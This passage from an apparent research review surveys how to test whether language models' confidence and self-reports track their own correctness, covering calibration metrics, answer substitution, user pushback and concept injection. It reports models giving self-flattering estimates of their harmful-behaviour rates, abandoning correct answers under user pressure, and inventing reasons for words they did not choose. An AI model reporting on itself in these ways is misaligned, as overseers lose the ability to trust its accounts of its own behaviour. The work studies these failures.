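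Ghosh and colleagues found this problem when they compared confidence labels with the agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, after recalibrating both. The labels had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but the agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, recalibrated verbal confidence never rose above 50%. It stayed close to the overall share of right answers, about 28%, which keeps ECE low but gives little information about any particular answer.

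### Yes-or-no reports and d′

When a report is only "yes" or "no", the obvious score is the share of reports that match the outcome. But a model that gets 90% of its answers right can reach 90% agreement by always replying "yes". The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), from signal detection theory, corrects for this:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of right answers that got a "yes" report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that got one. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The measure is called type-2 d′ when it is applied to reports in this way. A value of 0 means the reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

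Park and colleagues' TriviaQA figures for Gemini 3 Flash imply that the model reported knowing the answer for 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, so d′ = 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68.

| Model | Task answers right | Reports that match the outcome | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

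All three models would have had a higher match rate if they had always replied "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest match rate and the highest d′, because it replied "yes" to only about half of the questions it got wrong.

Type-2 d′ is useful when the only reports available are binary. It assumes that the underlying confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with how readily the model answers "yes". Cacioli found ratios of the two spreads between 0.78 and 1.18 for confidence based on token probabilities, so the assumption is not safe. If the reports are graded, the experimenter can use AUROC, which doesn't need this assumption.

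### Allowing for ability at the task with meta-d′

A model that is better at a task can give better confidence reports without being better at monitoring itself. Suppose it has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. In signal detection theory, each sentence produces an internal number, and the model answers "positive" if that number exceeds a threshold. An ideal observer would base its confidence on how far the number is from the threshold. When the numbers for positive and negative sentences are further apart, the model makes fewer mistakes and those mistakes fall closer to the threshold, so its confidence separates right from wrong answers more sharply.

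For the task itself, d′ measures the distance between the two kinds of sentence. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, measures how much of the available information the ratings use. A model with a d′ of 2.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 has an M-ratio of 0.7. A model with a d′ of 1.0 and a meta-d′ of 0.9 has an M-ratio of 0.9, so its ratings use a larger share of weaker evidence, though they separate right answers from wrong ones less well. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that a ratio above 1 means the ratings draw on information beyond what drove the answers, which could happen if the model keeps processing the question after it has answered.

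Servajean and Servajean applied the measure to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, with at least 10,000 trials per model per task. Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and the optimum. In one task, the models had to detect whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of each of the other two models, but its lead in M-ratio was too small to establish a practical difference.

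Meta-d′ is worth the trouble when the experimenter wants to compare models or tasks that differ in difficulty, and only where the task offers two answers. Open questions such as "What is the capital of France?" don't qualify. Cacioli had first used the M-ratio for such questions, treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. The replacement is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, divided by the entropy of correctness:

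I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

This is the fraction of the uncertainty about correctness that the report removes. In the 100-question example, it is 0 for model A and 0.30 for model B. Cacioli used token probabilities instead of verbal reports, and the four models tested scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on TriviaQA.

### Could a stranger have predicted it?

A test for self-knowledge must compare the model with predictors that have no special access to it, because a model can score well just by recognizing the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong.

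One such predictor is a simple classifier that uses only the question's wording. The experimenter trains it on some questions and the model's record on them, then scores it on the rest. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes how such a predictor can exploit a question's topic. If a model does badly on history, a predictor that recognizes history questions will look self-aware on average, but it will predict failure on a question about Lincoln even when the model knows the answer. Ghosh and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another, and compared them with a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the prompt. At the layer where the probe first became informative, it did no better than the word-count classifier in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual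 dataset.

Another test is whether a model predicts its own correctness better than a second model does. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each of them would answer MMLU questions correctly. When they saw only the question, the two models predicted Qwen's results about equally well, and Llama's too. If each model had a private signal of its own confidence, it should have predicted its own results better than the other model did.

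*Masked by Consensus* (2026) identifies a weakness in comparing a model's predictions of its own correctness with a second model's predictions. Models often fail on the same questions, so the second model can predict the first's failures from its own difficulty with a question. The two may then score equally even if each has information about itself that the other lacks. Questions that only one model answers correctly are more informative, because on these the second model's own difficulty leads to the wrong prediction.

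The third predictor is a description of language models in general. The experimenter keeps the question and supporting information the same, but asks how a typical capable AI system would do instead of how "you" would do. If the answers about a typical system predict the model's results equally well, asking about "you" has not improved the prediction.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied all of these comparisons except the trained classifier to reports about behaviour. They took nine public evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools, and divided each into conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was a school or university subject, and the outcome was how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. The model predicted its rate for each condition, and the score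 was the correlation r between predicted and measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar chose the prompts on one part of the data and scored them once on another. They also estimated the highest correlation that noise in the measured rates would allow, and dropped cases where the behaviour hardly varied or was too noisy.

Six of the 12 systems tested were small to mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without written reasoning.

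| Information in the prompt | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of other models' self-reports) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 with the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of other models' answers about themselves) |

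More information improved the predictions, but asking about "you" didn't. With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The 0.35 is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging several models' answers removes noise that remains in a single model's answers. Another analysis avoids this problem by comparing each model's answers with one model's behaviour at a time. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

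This result would mean little if all models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to one model. In a test of which subjects a model finds hard, the share was about 4%, so a model had almost nothing specific to itself to report. In tests of whether agents follow company policy, it was up to about 97%. The poor self-reports on the policy tests are therefore better evidence against self-knowledge, although a model that sees only the start of a long task may be unable to predict how it will go.

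After allowing for the average behaviour of the other models, answers based on the exact questions still had a small partial correlation (0.12) with the model's own behaviour. This could come from self-knowledge or from a better reading of the questions. The one clear effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, when models had only a description of the situation, their estimates of their own rate were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

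The larger models' self-reports were no better on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, though the interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, is consistent with a modest gain. The finding also doesn't apply directly to confidence in a single answer. Gemma formed a state related to its confidence while reading a single question and answer, but a model doesn't compute a rate across hundreds of situations while reading one prompt.

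### How recent models score

Hou and colleagues made the broadest comparison with people. They had 54 models, the largest with 141 billion parameters, answer French two-choice questions and rate their confidence, as 181 people had done in an earlier study. The models were right less often than the people (66% against 72%) but more confident (86% against 79%). The models' average AUROC was 0.573, compared with 0.714 for the people, and 47 of the 54 models scored below the human figure.

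The models' token probabilities predicted correctness better than their verbal confidence did. In the 41 models where Hou and colleagues could read the probabilities of both options often enough, token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.763, against 0.569 for verbal confidence on the same items. They chose the cut-off for "often enough" after seeing the data, but with a looser one token probabilities still gave 0.705. The models therefore have information about correctness that is mostly missing from their reports. The gap between models and people was much smaller among the nine largest models that answered directly (0.026, with a wide margin of error), so the average is weak evidence about the best current systems. Hou and colleagues also tested no closed models.

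*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. The models answered each question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. In the clean condition, the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the buried condition it held many others too. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, Sánchez published the number of answers and the share that were right in each of four confidence bands, which is enough to calculate an approximate AUROC.

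| Model and condition | Right, among answers with a stated confidence | Reports of 90 or higher | AUROC from the four bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | 82.9% | 123 of 123 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 78.9% | 118 of 123 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5, clean | 89.4% | 97 of 123 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5, buried | 80.5% | 81 of 118 | 0.70 |

The bands hide any useful differences between, say, 95% and 99%, and 41 questions is a small sample. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence in the top band averaged about 98%, but only 81 to 83% of those answers were right, so its calibration was also poor. Fable 5's top band was almost exactly calibrated in the clean condition (94.5% stated, 94.8% right).

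The grading also affects these results. Across all six models in the buried condition, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or higher. When Sánchez applied a provisional human review of the grades, which accepted more of the answers, that share fell to about 50%.

### When most reports are alike

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness. The models had to match the answers to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45, and state their confidence in each match. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer. Without any framing, Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, GPT-5.6 Sol 63% and DeepSeek V4 23%. Guessing would give 33%.

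| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |

These figures pool four framings of the task. Lee warns that DeepSeek V4's near-zero correlation isn't a sign of calibration, since its confidence hardly varied. A nearly constant report can still correlate strongly with correctness, though Lee says it can't. In the example of 100% for right answers and 99% for wrong ones, the standard deviation of the reported confidence is only about half a point, but the correlation is 1.

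AUROC is limited mainly by how many reports share the same value. In the buried condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave only five reports below 90, and four of them were for wrong answers. But the other 22 wrong answers were in the top band with nearly all the right ones, so its AUROC could not rise far above 0.5. A low AUROC can therefore mean that a model rarely expresses doubt, even if the doubts it does express are well placed. Publishing the full distribution of reports for right and wrong answers lets readers distinguish this from doubts placed at random.

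Fable 5's 324 matches all concern the same three texts, and the matches within a session depend on one another, because a model that gets two right must get the third right as well. Lee's significance tests treat the matches as independent, so a correlation of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.03 is very weak evidence that Fable 5's confidence tracks correctness on this task, and no evidence about other tasks.

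### What a good score leaves open

Even if a model's reports beat the question-only classifier, the second model and the generic description, they may rely on cues that none of these picked up. Park and colleagues tried to rule out familiarity with the topic as a cue by asking about invented events. They first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions and answers, and it then got about 52% right, with a d′ of only 0.20. After they used ordinary trivia to train it to report what it knows, d′ on the invented events rose to 0.65. General familiarity with the topic can't explain this increase. But the model had seen half of these questions during training, so it could have learned to say "yes" to questions it recognized, without checking whether it could recall the answer.

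A score also doesn't show which internal variable the reports depend on. For example, Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 is compatible with both cached retrieval and just-in-time computation.

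## Changing the facts to see whether the report follows

In the 100-question example, model B was right 90% of the time after "sure" and 30% of the time after "unsure", which gave an AUROC of 0.81. Suppose that 50 of the questions were about capital cities and 50 about medieval bishops, and that model B said "sure" for every capital and "unsure" for every bishop. Its reports would then depend only on the topic, not on the answers it gave. The 45 right answers and 5 wrong answers about capitals all got the same report, so the AUROC for capitals alone is 0.50. The AUROC for bishops alone is also 0.50, for the same reason. The overall 0.81 comes entirely from model B being right more often about capitals than about bishops.

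In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated their confidence before answering and again afterwards. Confidence stated before answering already predicted correctness, and confidence stated afterwards was generally only modestly better at doing so. The largest gains came on mathematical tasks, where working through the problem raised AUROC substantially.

To test whether a model assesses its answer or only the question, the experimenter has to keep the question the same and change the outcome. Comparing different questions can't distinguish the two.

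### One question, two outcomes

Take a question q with a right answer a₁ and a wrong answer a₀. The experimenter puts each answer into the prompt in turn and asks the model how likely it is to be correct. With R as the stated confidence and an arrow for a value that the experimenter sets, the effect of correctness on the report is

effect = E[R | q, A ← a₁] − E[R | q, A ← a₀],

averaged over many questions. Difficulty can't contribute, because q is the same in both terms. For a model that judges only the question, the effect is zero, however high its AUROC.

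When Kumaran and colleagues swapped Gemma's internal state between trials, the report changed although the answer in the prompt was exactly as right or wrong as before. Here, the experimenter instead changes the fact and checks whether the report changes, without editing the network's activations. A positive result therefore leaves open which internal variable carried the information.

The design's weakness is that the model learns about the change only through text, which may contain cues that let its report follow the outcome without the model assessing the answer. If an experimenter asks for the capital of Australia and replaces the correct answer, "Canberra", with "a banana", the model can reject the replacement just by noticing that it isn't a city. "Sydney" is a better test because it is a city. An answer's length, spelling and supposed author can also be cues, as can a user's statement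 that the answer is wrong.

### Replacing the answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 1,929 TriviaQA questions with three kinds of wrong answer written by GPT-4o. Hard substitutes were plausible and close in meaning to the right answer, easy ones were on topic but clearly wrong, and unrelated ones came from another subject. Gemma judged whether each of these answers was correct, and did the same for its own answer to every question. The researchers then compared its stated confidence across the substitutes.

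| Answer shown | Wrong answers that Gemma accepted | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own, when wrong | 59% | – |
| Hard substitute | 31% | 0.31 |
| Easy substitute | 11% | 0.12 |
| Unrelated substitute | 2% | 0.06 |

Stated confidence depends on the answer as well as the question, since it differed between the three kinds of substitute for the same questions. All three kinds are equally wrong, so something other than correctness must explain the drop from 0.31 to 0.06, presumably plausibility. That is reasonable behaviour for a judge with incomplete knowledge, but it means that an experimenter can make the effect almost as large as they like by choosing less plausible wrong answers.

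The first two rows differ in difficulty, because Gemma's own errors are on questions it got wrong, while most of the hard substitutes replaced answers it had got right. The rows therefore aren't clear evidence that the model favours its own answers. The prompt also called the substitutes "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) isolates this cue by placing the same answer either in the assistant's message or in the user's. Any difference in confidence must then come from the supposed author, because the answer is equally right or wrong in both places.

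*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) used harder substitutes, wrong answers that another model had given to the same question. The model's stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the right answer than for these substitutes. It was 0.044 higher for the model's own wrong answers than for the substitutes, so the model was about as confident in its own wrong answers as in the right one.

The model's stated confidence also changed with the form of the answer. A right answer in its standard form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the first alternative form. An experiment that compares right answers in standard form with wrong answers in unusual spellings would therefore partly measure how familiar the spelling is.

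The 0.056 and Gemma's results come from different set-ups, so the gap between them isn't meaningful. Still, the errors users will encounter are the ones real models make, and other models seem prone to accept them as correct. These errors are therefore the better choice for testing how useful the reports would be in practice.

A related check needs no answer key. If ten candidate answers to a question exclude one another, their probabilities of being correct can't add up to more than 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidates per question using P(True), the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the prompt asks whether an answer is correct. The total was often above 1, even on questions the model had answered correctly. The model is then giving high ratings to several incompatible answers, so a high rating for the right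 one is weak evidence that the model can distinguish it from the wrong ones.

### Predicting which errors the model can correct

In their main experiment, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer 7,227 questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second one. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new ones were right.

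The model's stated confidence hardly predicted which of these changes would succeed (AUROC 0.524). A probe on the activations at the newline after the answer, the position where Gemma also stores its confidence, did somewhat better, at 0.614. With substituted wrong answers, stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.52, and the probe scored between 0.81 and 0.86.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error but doesn't communicate it. The low score for stated confidence only weakly supports the claim that the model doesn't communicate this, because Gemma had rated how likely the displayed answer was to be right. Ideally, a wrong answer gets a low rating whether or not the model could find a better one. A fair comparison would ask Gemma how likely its next answer is to be right.

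The probe could also score well by picking up how well Gemma knows the topic, which brings back the problem of difficulty. Gemma had answered most of the questions correctly before the researchers replaced its answers, so a successful correction often just means that it knew the answer all along. For the model's own answers, Kumaran and colleagues controlled for difficulty using the share of 20 sampled answers that were right. Adding the probe score still improved the prediction of a correct second answer, but only from an AUROC of 0.915 to 0.934.

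They also claim that every behavioural signal was at or near chance with the substituted answers. This is true of stated confidence, but not of the gap between the scores for "Y" and "N" when Gemma judged the answer, which in their own results predicted successful correction with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.71.

The team then edited activations and scored each edit by the d′ of Gemma's verdicts. Hiding the answer lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline alone brought it back to 0.89. Ablating the newline had an effect only when the researchers also ablated the last token of the answer. Information about correctness can evidently reach the verdict through the newline and by at least one other route.

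### Comparing attempts of equal difficulty

Substituted answers are of limited use for evaluating reports on answers the model produces itself. The alternative is to let right and wrong answers occur naturally and compare only answers to equally difficult questions.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this for verbal confidence. It grouped attempts by difficulty, computed an AUROC within every group that contained both right and wrong attempts, and weighted the groups by their number of right-wrong pairs. The average over nine benchmarks and four models was 0.74. Model B from the capitals and bishops example would have scored 0.50. So in these models, verbal confidence contains a good deal of information about whether an attempt is right, beyond the measured difficulty of the question.

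How much of the 0.74 reflects the answer depends on how difficulty is measured. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) used the share of a population of models that got a problem wrong. That share had a rank correlation with human difficulty of 0.35 on one dataset and 0.54 on another. A problem can also be easy for most models but hard for the one under test. Differences in difficulty that the measure misses remain within the groups and can still raise the AUROC.

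In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues avoided estimating difficulty by building it into the images. In the task of comparing two patches of visual noise, the contrasts were

left = 0.28 − Δ/2 and right = 0.28 + Δ/2,

so Δ fixes both the correct answer and the objective difficulty. A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same image, but a new random noise pattern with the same Δ gives a new image on which it may do better or worse.

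In a regression that gave each band of difficulty its own baseline, right answers went with a larger gap between the two answers' scores. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect was very clear in the contrast task (a coefficient of 4.12, about 53 times its standard error). It was weaker but still present (odds ratio 1.36) when the model compared the populations of two cities, where it got only 61.8% of 50,000 pairs right.

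This design gives the model less to exploit than any of the others, because the random noise doesn't indicate which side is correct, but it is vulnerable to response bias. If a model is biased towards "above" when it judges which of two circles is larger, then at the same objective difficulty it will give large gaps and right answers when the upper circle is larger, and small gaps and wrong answers when the lower one is. The gap then predicts correctness partly because of the bias. In the size task, Qwen would have chosen "below" only about 12.5% of the time for circles of equal size, so response bias probably explains some of the effect there. Qwen was also biased towards the first city in each pair.

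Kumaran and colleagues treat the gap between two token scores as a separate signal from a verbal report. The closest they came to testing a report was a follow-up in which Qwen could keep its contrast judgement or withhold it. The prompt told Qwen to withhold any answer it judged less than 60% likely to be correct. Among images of similar difficulty, Qwen was more likely to withhold its answer when the gap was smaller.

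Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. It was right on 99.95% of the answers it stood by, but also on 91.2% of those it withheld. As a report on correctness, its choice to stand by or withhold an answer was therefore very badly calibrated against the 60% rule. The AUROC of that choice is only about 0.57, because Qwen withheld most of its right answers as well as the wrong ones.

The method also needs a known scale of difficulty. For questions about scenes of simple objects, the researchers made the images harder by blurring them. The gap still predicted correctness after accounting for the amount of blur, but it no longer shrank for wrong answers as the images became clearer. The researchers can't say whether this is because of the model or because blur removes information without favouring either answer.

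### Rewriting the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an experimenter can change that reasoning too. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, studied models that describe an image, reason about it, answer, and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative, kept the rest, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the eleven possible ratings before and after the change. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, and counted anything up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged.

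| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B: nearly unchanged | VL-Calibration-4B: nearly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

VL-Calibration-4B is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained to give better calibrated confidence. Yang and colleagues take the table as evidence that confidence is largely independent of the reasoning behind it, and that the calibration training made this worse.

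Only the last row, where the answer itself changes, tests tracking. The instructions for writing alternative descriptions and reasoning required them to keep the same final answer, so a good report of whether that answer is right has little reason to change. The answer row does compare different answers, but two of them can both be wrong, and then the report again shouldn't change. Yang and colleagues add that *ADVICE*, by Seo and colleagues, found that swapping the answer barely affected stated confidence in text-only models. This can't hold for every model and every kind of substitute, because Gemma's confidence fell sharply with some of its substituted answers.

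A second experiment used 18,295 sets of reasoning, written by a larger model that knew the right answer. The researchers planted a single error in the description, the reasoning or the answer, and measured

score = average of (confidence with the good version − confidence with the flawed version).

For the answer, this is the effect of correctness defined earlier.

| Model | AUROC | ECE | Score over the three parts |
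|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.537 | 0.432 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.764 | 0.116 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.561 | 0.402 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.768 | 0.081 | 0.065 |

Calibration training greatly improved the two standard scores, AUROC and ECE, but the models became no better at telling good versions from flawed ones, as one would expect if they had learned which questions they tend to get wrong. Better AUROC and ECE alone therefore don't show that a model has become better at telling the versions apart.

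However, the low scores may be partly due to the design of the test. The examples with flawed descriptions or flawed reasoning still had the right final answer, so two of the three parts again left the outcome unchanged. At the 8B size, most of the effect came from the answer. If the other two parts contributed nothing, an average of 0.084 would mean about 0.25 for the answer alone, which is not negligible. The planted errors were also subtle. Another model judging a sample of pairs identified the flawed version only 72 to 76% of the time.

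Here too, a model could rely on a visible cue. When the experimenters changed the answer, the reasoning above it still led to the original one, so a model could lower its confidence because of the mismatch, without knowing which answer was correct. Changing the reasoning as well, so that it leads coherently to a wrong answer, would remove this cue.

Two further tests concern whether the model uses its reasoning at all. As Yang and colleagues blocked the model's access to up to three quarters of its reasoning, its stated confidence fell modestly, but it rose when they blocked all of it. They also looked at passages where the model had written "wait" or "let me recheck". Confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of these passages in Qwen3-VL-4B, with no general tendency to fall. Neither test changes the outcome, and a model that rechecks a step and fixes a mistake has no reason to become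 less confident. The second test would be more informative about whether confidence tracks correctness if it separated hesitations before wrong answers from those before right ones.

### Contradicting the model in conversation

A user who disputes a model's answer can get the model to change it. Tran (2026), *Not One Belief*, studied this with Qwen2.5-7B and 200 TriviaQA questions. After the model first answered, the user tried to persuade it of a specific wrong answer. Tran scored several measures of confidence before and after this attempt, on the 195 questions where both verbal reports were readable.

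| Measure | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token likelihood of the answer | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe trained on first answers | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Verbal confidence predicted correctness better after the user disagreed. The increase in AUROC is too large to be sampling error alone, since each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. But the disagreement also gave the model an obvious reason for doubt, and accuracy dropped from 59% to 44% as the model gave up right answers. The user's suggestion is always wrong in this experiment, so a model that states lower confidence whenever it gives in would raise its AUROC without knowing anything more about the question. The AUROCs before and after the disagreement were also computed on different sets of answers.

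That worry applies differently to token likelihood. A model can fluently repeat a wrong answer from the user's message, which may be why likelihood became so much less useful. P(True) remained useful because it fell by an average of 0.85 when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In those cases, the model gave the user's answer but rated it as false when asked separately.

Tran's other messages help to separate the contradiction from the answer that comes with it. All of them followed the same first answers.

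| User's message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please answer again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 |
| That's wrong, with no alternative | 12 | 71 | −0.16 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | −0.08 |
| That's wrong, and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | −0.14 |
| That's wrong, and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 |

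The fourth and sixth rows make the cleanest comparison, because the user contradicts the model in the same words and only the suggested answer differs. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the user suggested the right answer and fell by 15 when the user suggested a wrong one. Mean stated confidence dropped by almost the same amount in both cases, 0.15 and 0.17. On average, the model's stated confidence fell when the user contradicted it, and the size of the drop hardly depended on whether the contradiction had made its answer better or worse.

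This is consistent with the AUROC of 0.729, which depends on how the model ranked answers within one condition, not on the average. But it means a user can't take a drop in stated confidence as a sign that the new answer is worse. Mean confidence started far too low, at 0.28 for answers that were right 59% of the time, and fell to 0.10.

These results may be specific to the model. Tran describes this part of the work as exploratory and reports the AUROCs for only one model, one dataset and one kind of message. For Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell across all the main messages, including a plain request to answer again, on all six sets of questions. No other family of models showed this pattern, and on Phi-4 stated confidence rose.

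## Testing reports about states that experimenters plant

In the experiments with substituted answers and contradictions, the changed fact reached the model through text, which could contain cues. Experimenters can avoid this by changing the activations instead of the text. In concept injection, they add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations, ask the model whether it notices anything unusual, and score the reply against the concept they added.

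The added vector changes the network's activations, as in a representation test, and also creates the fact that the report is about, which a tracking test needs. Using one vector for both purposes makes the design efficient but also causes its main difficulty.

### How often Claude detects an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Lindsey told each model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey used Gurnee and colleagues' "Tell me about" method to make vectors for 50 random words, and added a vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

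Another model judged the replies. A trial counted as a success if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept word, and identified the concept correctly. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The production models claimed no injections in 100 control trials.

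With a hit rate H of 0.20 and a false-alarm rate F of 0, a yes-or-no report has

AUROC = (1 + H − F) / 2 = 0.60.

A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" is very weak evidence against one. If half the trials contain an injection and every unsuccessful reply is a "no", 44% of the "no" replies are wrong (0.8 / 1.8). With one trial for each of 50 words, the 95% interval for the 20% success rate runs from about 11% to 33%, and picking the best layer and strength probably inflates that rate.

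Control trials matter because models differ in how readily they answer "yes". Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injections that had not happened. Base models, which had no training as assistants, also gave many false alarms, and none had a success rate above its false-alarm rate.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria. Two roughly match the two tests, and neither test covers the other two.

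| Criterion | What it requires | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the internal state is correct | Tracking test, if there are control trials |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state were different | Representation test |
| Internality | The state does not influence the description through text the model has already produced | Neither |
| Metacognitive representation | The description comes from a representation of the state, not from turning the state directly into words | Neither |

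Grounding requires the described state to cause the report. The representation claim is slightly different because it concerns a variable for the answer class, here "yes, I notice something". The "bread" vector is what the model is meant to notice, so finding the variable for noticing it requires a separate experiment.

Internality excludes a model that writes a few sentences about bread, reads them and concludes that someone has tampered with it, even though such a model could pass both tests. The rule about order excludes replies like Opus 4.1's in one of Lindsey's trials, where the model denied detecting anything, then used the word "amphitheaters" out of place, remarked that this was odd and correctly named the concept.

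Lindsey does not claim to have shown the fourth criterion directly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) explains why accurate reports can't establish it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length could reliably detect injections without representing the activation as a state of the model.

### When the injection supplies the word

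Suppose an experimenter injects a vector for "bread" into a model's activations and asks, "What are you thinking about?" The vector raises the score of the word "bread", so the model says "bread". On control trials it says something else. The reports match the planted state perfectly, and the injection causes them, but this doesn't show that the model observed anything. A model that just completes the sentence with the highest-scoring word would give the same replies.

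Lindsey's yes-or-no question is meant to prevent this, because a push towards "bread" doesn't directly produce a "yes". He tested two ways the vector might still do so indirectly. One is by making the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, but the same vectors produced no extra "yes" replies to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, did find such a shift, although it didn't explain the results on harder versions of the task.

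The other possibility is that the model says "yes" because this lets it talk about bread. Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing would talk about a concept of its choice, which let it talk about bread whether it answered "yes" or "no". Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

Performance depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" replies from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. Counting "yes" replies alone would have shown a large effect.

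*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes an injection that made a report less accurate. The experimenter put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When the experimenter also injected "bread" into the activations before that reply, Opus 4.1 often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. Injecting it after the reply had no similar effect. The model's account of its intention therefore depends on its earlier activations, which supports grounding, but the account was false because the experimenter had written the word.

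### Labels that the input already gives away

Injection at least keeps any sign of the planted state out of the text. Other experiments on self-report take their labels from the model's ordinary activations, so the model may be able to predict the label from the text alone. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) measured a model's activations along a direction for many sentences and split the values into two groups. They then showed the model sentences labelled by group and had it predict the labels of new ones.

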